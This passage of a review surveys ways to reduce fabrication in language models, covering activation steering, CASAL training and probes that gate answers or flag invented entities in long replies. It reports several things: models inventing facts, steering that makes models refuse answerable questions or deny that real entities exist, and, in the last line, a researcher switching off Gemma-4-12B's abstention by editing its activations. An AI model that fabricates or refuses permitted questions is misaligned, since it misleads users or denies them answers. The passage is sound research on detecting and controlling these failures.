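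They then steered with the celebrity direction, which they computed by averaging the two-number summaries of each group, mapping the averages back into activation space, and taking the difference. Adding a negative multiple of this direction made the model fabricate less about unknown entities in the other categories. Moderate doses left answers about known entities largely unaffected in most categories, but extreme doses made the model fail to recognise real things. When asked about the nonexistent "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder" without steering, Llama listed headaches, facial pain and numbness as symptoms. With a negative multiple, it replied that the disorder appears to be fictional, and with a positive one it invented different symptoms.

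This is the best evidence that a direction learned from names of people also controls fabrication about diseases, proteins and law. The size of the effect is harder to judge, because the main text plots the steering results without giving rates. Another language model decided whether each reply contained invented information, and it agreed with human labels 95% of the time. Large positive doses raise fabrication at first and then lower it, which Ardoin and colleagues attribute to noise in the damaged text.

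At very large negative doses, between −8 and −16, the sparse direction produced fewer incoherent replies than an ordinary difference-of-means direction for the same amount of remaining fabrication. This is useful for choosing a direction, though the method works best at smaller doses.

They report similar findings in two Qwen2.5 models and in Falcon-Mamba-7B. Falcon-Mamba is an unusual test because it isn't a transformer and has no attention heads. Gemma may retrieve fewer facts about an unfamiliar name because later attention heads take less information from it. Steering in Falcon-Mamba can't work exactly this way, although another part of the model may do a similar job.

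In one control, they trained the classifier on questions that need no facts about the entity, such as one asking for the last letter of "Marie Curie", and it then sorted the original questions almost at random. They conclude that the signal reflects the model's response to a request for facts, not just whether the name is known. Their medical result weakens this inference, since medical questions do ask for facts and training on them also ended near chance. A more informative test would be to train the classifier on celebrity questions and apply it to last-letter questions. If it still separated real from invented names, it would be detecting the names after all.

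### A familiar name and an unknown fact

Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so the activation at a token depends only on the text up to that point. If a question names LeBron James before asking about his birth date or his dentist, a signal read at his name cannot distinguish the two questions, whichever direction is used.

Steering at that token has the same limit. In the made-up example, LeBron James was at 1.4 along d and the model abstained above 9. A dose of more than 7.6 makes it decline both the question about the dentist and the one about his birth date. In a real model, later layers might respond differently to the two questions because they combine the edited name with the rest of the question, but the edit itself doesn't specify which question to refuse. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the same problem without any edit when it invented an answer about Karpathy's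 papers.

Ferrando and colleagues avoided this limit with their uncertainty latents, which predict wrong answers, by reading them after the whole question.

| | Entity-recognition latents | Uncertainty latents |
|---|---|---|
| Where they are read | Last token of the name | After the whole question |
| Groups compared | Known and unknown entities | Right and wrong answers |
| Questions the model declined | Not relevant, since the model completes sentences | Left out |
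| How latents are ranked | Difference in how often they fire | Difference in average value |

They changed the ranking because a model may be somewhat unsure even when it gets the answer right. A latent could then be active in both groups, only more strongly in one, and a score that counts how often it fires would miss it. They used the t-statistic instead:

t = (mean for right answers − mean for wrong answers) / √(s_r²/n_r + s_w²/n_w)

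Here s_r and s_w are the standard deviations in the two groups, and n_r and n_w are the numbers of answers. Suppose a latent averages 1 on 200 right answers and 2 on 200 wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. The denominator is √(4/200 + 4/200) = 0.2, so t is −5. If the latent is above zero on almost every question, its separation score is close to zero, but a t of −5 is still very unlikely to arise by chance for a single latent. As before, they computed a score for each entity type and preferred latents whose weakest score was highest.

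A large t doesn't mean that a latent is a good detector, because t grows with the number of questions even if the groups overlap heavily. If its values were normally distributed, the latent in this example would have an AUROC of only 0.64. The best real latent, at layer 13 of 18 in Gemma 2B, reached 0.732. On the same assumption, a threshold on that latent that wrongly flagged 5% of right answers would catch about 22% of wrong ones. The test also left out the basketball players, because the model refused nearly all of those questions.

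The experiment used the latent as a detector, so it can't establish that raising the latent would make a model decline the question about the dentist and answer the one about the birthday. The latent might also respond more to the question than to the model's memory, since some questions are hard for any model and a detector could do fairly well by recognising their wording.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tests whether its probes rely only on features of the question. It compares each probe with classifiers that use the question's text, its subject and an estimate of its difficulty, but not the model's activations. In Qwen3-1.7B, a probe for right and wrong answers scored between 2.5 points below and 3 points above the best of these classifiers, depending on which questions were included. Most of the probe's performance could therefore have come from the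 question alone.

On balanced samples from PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, the Llama 3.2 3B probe beat the text classifiers by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B. When Kazei trained the Llama probe on one of three question sets and tested it on another, it kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while the Qwen and Gemma probes lost most of theirs. He points out that Meta's fine-tuning taught Llama 3 to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly, which may have strengthened the signal.

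He also steered Qwen3-1.7B along the direction for correct answers. The few answers that changed were mostly borderline cases, and pushing in opposite directions had similar effects, so the size of the push probably mattered more than its direction. But Qwen3-1.7B has little of this signal to steer. A better test would steer Llama 3.2 3B and measure abstention rather than accuracy.

### Events after the training cutoff

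Events after a model's training cutoff can involve a new name or a new fact about a familiar one. A song released last month has an unfamiliar name, and the post-cutoff songs Ferrando and colleagues tested did tend to activate the unknown-entity latent. But the winner of this year's Academy Award for best actor is a new fact about a familiar award, so a familiarity signal at the award's name may not show that the model lacks the answer.

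Kazei's dataset contains 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, of which 488 concern events after the cutoff. Qwen3-1.7B answered 95 of those correctly and 246 wrongly, and declined 147. It declined none of the 296 questions about earlier events, although it got more than half of them wrong. Nearly every post-cutoff question mentions a year, and nearly every refusal opens by mentioning the model's knowledge cutoff. The model seems to react more to the date than to a gap in its knowledge.

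Kazei then steered the model with an abstention direction, which separates refusals from wrong answers, rather than a familiarity direction. He added it once, at the last token of the prompt, for 30 post-cutoff questions that the model had answered wrongly and 30 questions that it had answered correctly.

| Length of the push, relative to the activation | Wrong answers that became abstentions | Correct answers that stayed correct |
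|---|---|---|
| No push | 0% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 13% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 57% |
| 1.8 | 30% | 53% |

At a push of 0.9, the model abstained on 9 of the 30 questions it had answered wrongly, but it also lost 13 of its 30 correct answers. Nine of those 13 became wrong answers rather than abstentions, so counting only abstentions would miss most of the damage. The model often opened with a cautious phrase and then gave a different fact.

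Pushing the other way also had a drawback, because the model made up answers instead of declining. Of 30 questions that it had declined, it still declined 5 after a push slightly longer than the activation, and it answered 23 wrongly. This is what one would expect if the facts were never in the training data.

In Gemma 2 2B, adding a steering vector about a third as long as the activation turned 30% of wrong answers into abstentions, compared with 3 to 7% for random vectors of the same length, so the effect there depends on the direction. Llama 3.2 3B already declined 475 of the 487 post-cutoff questions it failed to answer correctly, so it gave few wrong answers to test. These are small samples from a single-author preprint, and nobody independently checked the reference answers to 400 of the questions, all about events after the cutoff.

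### Missing answers and false premises

Some questions have no answer, such as a question about a detail the passage never mentions. When Nguyen and colleagues scaled up the abstention-promoting parts of their models, abstention rose about as much on answerable questions as on unanswerable ones. A familiarity direction would be even less useful for telling the two apart when the passage is about something the model knows well.

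A question with a false premise, such as why LeBron James gave up professional tennis, also combines familiar things, and the right reply is to reject the premise. Che and Li's results give reason to doubt that strengthening an "unfamiliar" signal would help a model do this accurately. Steering more than doubled the number of replies that denied the entity existed or rejected the premise. Every question in that experiment was about an entity from Wikidata, so many of those replies probably denied the existence of real films, songs, players or cities.

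## Can steering be turned into a dependable safeguard against fabrication?

Steering is not yet a usable safeguard against fabrication, for two reasons. A fixed amount of steering shifts known entities as far as unknown ones, so the model loses some good answers. Steering also seems to depend on an existing tendency to abstain, which some models lack. In Brzezinka's study, Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B never abstained in 1,600 answers each, including 400 about invented entities, although probes on their activations could tell invented names from real ones.

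Nobody has tested whether steering can create the habit of abstaining in these models. Moderate steering makes a famous name's activation resemble an invented name's, but these models already answer questions about invented names, so steering may only lead to another confident answer.

The first obstacle has a partial remedy, which is to let the dose depend on the question. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, averages the activations of a few SAE latents associated with abstention and converts the average into a gate g between 0 and 1:

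x_new = x + g(x) · αd

When the latents barely activate, g is close to zero and the model answers as usual. However, the model also gets almost no steering when an unknown entity fails to activate the latents.

### Training the effect into the weights

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, use steering to set a training target instead of editing activations at run time. CASAL stands for contrastive activation steering for amortized learning, where "amortized" means paying the cost once, in training. Yang and colleagues published the method at ICLR in 2026. It works as follows:

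1. Ask the model each training question ten times, with some randomness. Label the question known if at least seven answers are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong. Discard the rest.
2. Record the activation at the last token of each question in one middle layer, and average it separately over known and unknown questions.
3. Give each question a target activation. For unknown questions, add α times the difference between the two averages (unknown minus known). For known questions, subtract it.
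4. Train part of that layer's MLP to produce the targets, using squared error as the only loss, and leave all other weights unchanged.

In the made-up example, the difference between the two averages is (3, 4). With α = 1, Wilson Brown's target is (3, 6) + (3, 4) = (6, 10), and LeBron James's is (1, 1) − (3, 4) = (−2, −3). The gap between the group averages along d grows from 5 to 15, while a fixed dose would leave it at 5. Yang and colleagues used α = 4 for Llama 3.1 8B, which puts the targets nine times as far apart as the original averages.

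The labels are available only during training. Afterwards, the layer has to infer from its input which way to push, so it may still push the wrong way when an unknown entity looks familiar.

The table gives results before and after CASAL on questions outside the training set. The first three rows are for Llama 3.1 8B, and the last two are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also accepts images. Yang and colleagues trained only the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

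| Test questions | Fabrication on unknown questions | Refusal on known questions | Accuracy on known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, web questions (trained on its Wikipedia questions) | 50.7% → 32.4% | 7.9% → 11.7% | 95.8% → 90.1% |
| PopQA, held-out group | 74.4% → 23.4% | 18.2% → 19.1% | 91.1% → 84.3% |
| Ferrando and colleagues' entities (trained on TriviaQA) | 50.7% → 11.7% | 12.9% → 13.8% | 95.8% → 95.8% |
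| Photographs of dishes | 72.4% → 33.3% | 13.9% → 25.4% | 76.7% → 90.4% |
| Photographs of landmarks | 75.8% → 31.3% | 3.6% → 3.1% | 90.8% → 99% |

Steering reduces fabrication by 18 to 51 points. In the first two rows, it also lowers accuracy on questions the model could answer by about 6 or 7 points, and for dishes, refusals of known questions nearly double.

The third row tests transfer to a new dataset, but its starting values for fabrication and accuracy (50.74% and 95.82%) are identical to those for the TriviaQA web questions. Elsewhere, the paper gives the untrained model's accuracy on the new dataset's entities as 88.59%, so one set of numbers is probably a copying error. The final fabrication rate of 11.7% is low either way, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

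Yang and colleagues count a reply to an unknown question as a fabrication unless it contains a phrase from a list of refusals. Che and Li found that a rule of this kind overstated abstention under steering by 13 points. This can happen when a reply includes a refusal phrase but still offers an answer. For example, when asked who the mother of Prince Louis, Duke of Nemours was, the trained Llama once replied that it did not have information on him, then offered another duke with dates of birth and death. The method can also count a correct answer to a known question as a refusal. Before training, Llama's accuracy and refusal rates on known PopQA questions add up to 109%, so at least 9% of its replies counted as both.

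Yang and colleagues also trained the same model with three standard fine-tuning methods, which learn from whole replies. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that fine-tuning for abstention can leave a model either too cautious or still fabricating. On the held-out PopQA questions, all four methods had fabrication rates between 23% and 25%, so CASAL's advantage there was mainly that it needed less data and compute. With 640 training examples, it matched or beat the other methods trained on 12,800. A training run took two to five minutes on one GPU, excluding the time to sample ten answers per question, which the other methods also needed for their labels. On the transfer test, CASAL refused 14% of known questions, while the standard methods refused between 17% and 30%.

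Yang and colleagues also compared CASAL with steering at run time. Both reduced fabrication, but run-time steering cut accuracy on known questions from about 90% to about 10% by layer 30. The layer-30 result exaggerates the difference an operator would see, because layer 30 is almost the last of Llama's 32 layers and CASAL's training used layer 16.

CASAL doesn't clearly overcome the second obstacle. Before training, Llama and Qwen2.5-VL already abstained on at least about a quarter of the unknown questions in every test. The training loss only moves activations and includes no examples of abstention, so the later layers presumably must already be able to turn the new activations into "I don't know". Yang and colleagues did not try CASAL on a model that never abstains.

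### Reading the signal without changing it

A probe can also act as a gate. Software uses the probe to score the activation at the end of the question. Depending on the score, it lets the model answer, looks the fact up or returns a fixed "I don't know". The model doesn't need to have learned to abstain, because the software does it instead.

Brzezinka tested such a gate on 320 entities per model, none of which the probe had seen in training. He measured selective error by ranking the questions from most to least trusted, letting the model answer only the first, then the first two, and so on, and averaging the error rates at every stage. If a model gets two of four questions right, its selective error is 0.21 when the gate ranks those two first (the average of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2) and 0.79 when it ranks them last (the average of 1, 1, 2/3 and 1/2).

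The main competing method was semantic entropy, which measures how consistent a model's answers are. The model answers the question five times, and another model groups the answers by meaning. Answers spread over many groups suggest that the model is guessing. The entropy is −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is the share of answers in group i. It ranges from 0, when all five answers agree, to log 5 (about 1.61), when all five differ.

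| Model | Error rate with no gate | Selective error, probe | Selective error, five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.841 | 0.701 | 0.697 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.600 | 0.712 | 0.381 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.978 | 0.923 | 0.944 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.922 | 0.852 | 0.811 |
| Mean | 0.835 | 0.797 | 0.708 |

Checking five answers has the better average score (lower is better), but nearly all of its lead comes from Gemma-4. On the other three models, the means are 0.825 for the probe and 0.817 for the five answers. The judge counted most of Gemma-4's refusals as correct. Gemma-4 mainly refuses questions about unfamiliar entities, so a gate that ranks familiar names higher puts many of these "correct" replies last. When Brzezinka excluded the refusals, no gate ranked Gemma-4's remaining answers usefully.

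The probe needs only one pass over the question, which the model has to make anyway, while semantic entropy needs five full answers and a call to a second model. A system that can search a database can therefore use the probe to send doubtful questions there before the model writes anything. Brzezinka proposes this use but did not test the search step.

The probe is a weak guarantee of correct answers. Bielik's score of 0.701 means that, averaged over all cut-offs, about 70% of the answers the probe let through were wrong, though the questions were deliberately hard and included many obscure entities. The probe also learned to separate real names from invented ones, so its output is not the probability that an answer is correct. An operator would have to set the cut-off using right and wrong answers from the model in question.

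Probes may transfer between models better than steering directions do. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that a probe moved from one model to another kept 89 to 96% of its above-chance AUROC. On uncertain errors, a steering direction moved the same way raised abstention by only 30 to 79% as much as the second model's own direction did.

Good detection doesn't ensure a better outcome, however. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a probe led models to ask a clarifying question when a request lacked necessary details. Premature answers became less common in all four models, falling from 98% to 43% in one, but results on the final task improved significantly in only two.

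### Invented names inside a long answer

A gate that reads only the question can't detect a name that the model makes up partway through its reply, such as a court case in a legal summary. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model writes it.

Several models wrote long, detailed answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 labeled each name, date and citation in them after checking it on the web. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84%. In a test with planted errors, the procedure caught 729 of 904 and wrongly flagged about 16% of the true items. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because an error may be in just one token, such as the last digits of a year.

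On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe detected fabricated entities with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy adapted to long text. A probe trained together with small additions to the model's weights reached 0.90. It found 72% of the fabricated entities and wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones.

With a 10% false-alarm rate, an answer containing 20 correct entities has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of triggering at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. Software that stopped at the first flag would interrupt most long answers that were entirely correct. Highlighting doubtful names for the reader would do less damage.

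Obeso and colleagues tested stopping Llama 3.3 70B and returning an abstention whenever a token's score passed 0.5. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, this cut the share of questions the model attempted from 76.1% to 19.1% and raised its accuracy on attempted questions from 27.9% to 50.4%. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, but correct answers also fell, from about 212 to 96. The researchers consider that loss too high for practical use.

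These probes can also catch some errors about familiar entities that a signal read at the entity's name misses. If the model made up a name for LeBron James's dentist, for example, the probe could flag that name in the reply. The probes are less suited to catching false links between real things, such as a real city given as the wrong person's birthplace, because neither name is invented.

### Cost, selectivity and evidence

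| | Steering at run time | Training with CASAL | Reading with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Little computation, but the operator must edit activations on every request | Ten sampled answers per training question and a short training run, then nothing extra | Labelled examples for training, then a small calculation per question or token |
| Selectivity | The same push for every entity, unless a gate scales it | Pushes known and unknown questions apart, with some loss of accuracy on known ones | Leaves answers unchanged until a score crosses the cut-off, but a strict cut-off loses many correct ones |
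| Needs a habit of abstaining | Probably | Probably | No |
| Evidence | Large effects in several models, with few tests on known entities | One peer-reviewed paper, mostly short questions, scored by phrase matching | Preprint tests on several model families, including long answers |

The studies used different models, questions and scoring rules, so their percentages can't be used to rank the three approaches. For short questions to a model that already abstains, CASAL has the best evidence of reducing fabrication while keeping most good answers. For a model that never abstains, or a system that can look facts up, a probe is the safer choice because it doesn't depend on the model's own refusals. Plain steering is the easiest to try and adjust, but steering at a fixed strength does the least to prevent refusals of questions the model could answer. Anyone who can edit a model's activations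 can also switch off its abstention, as Brzezinka did in Gemma-4-12B.
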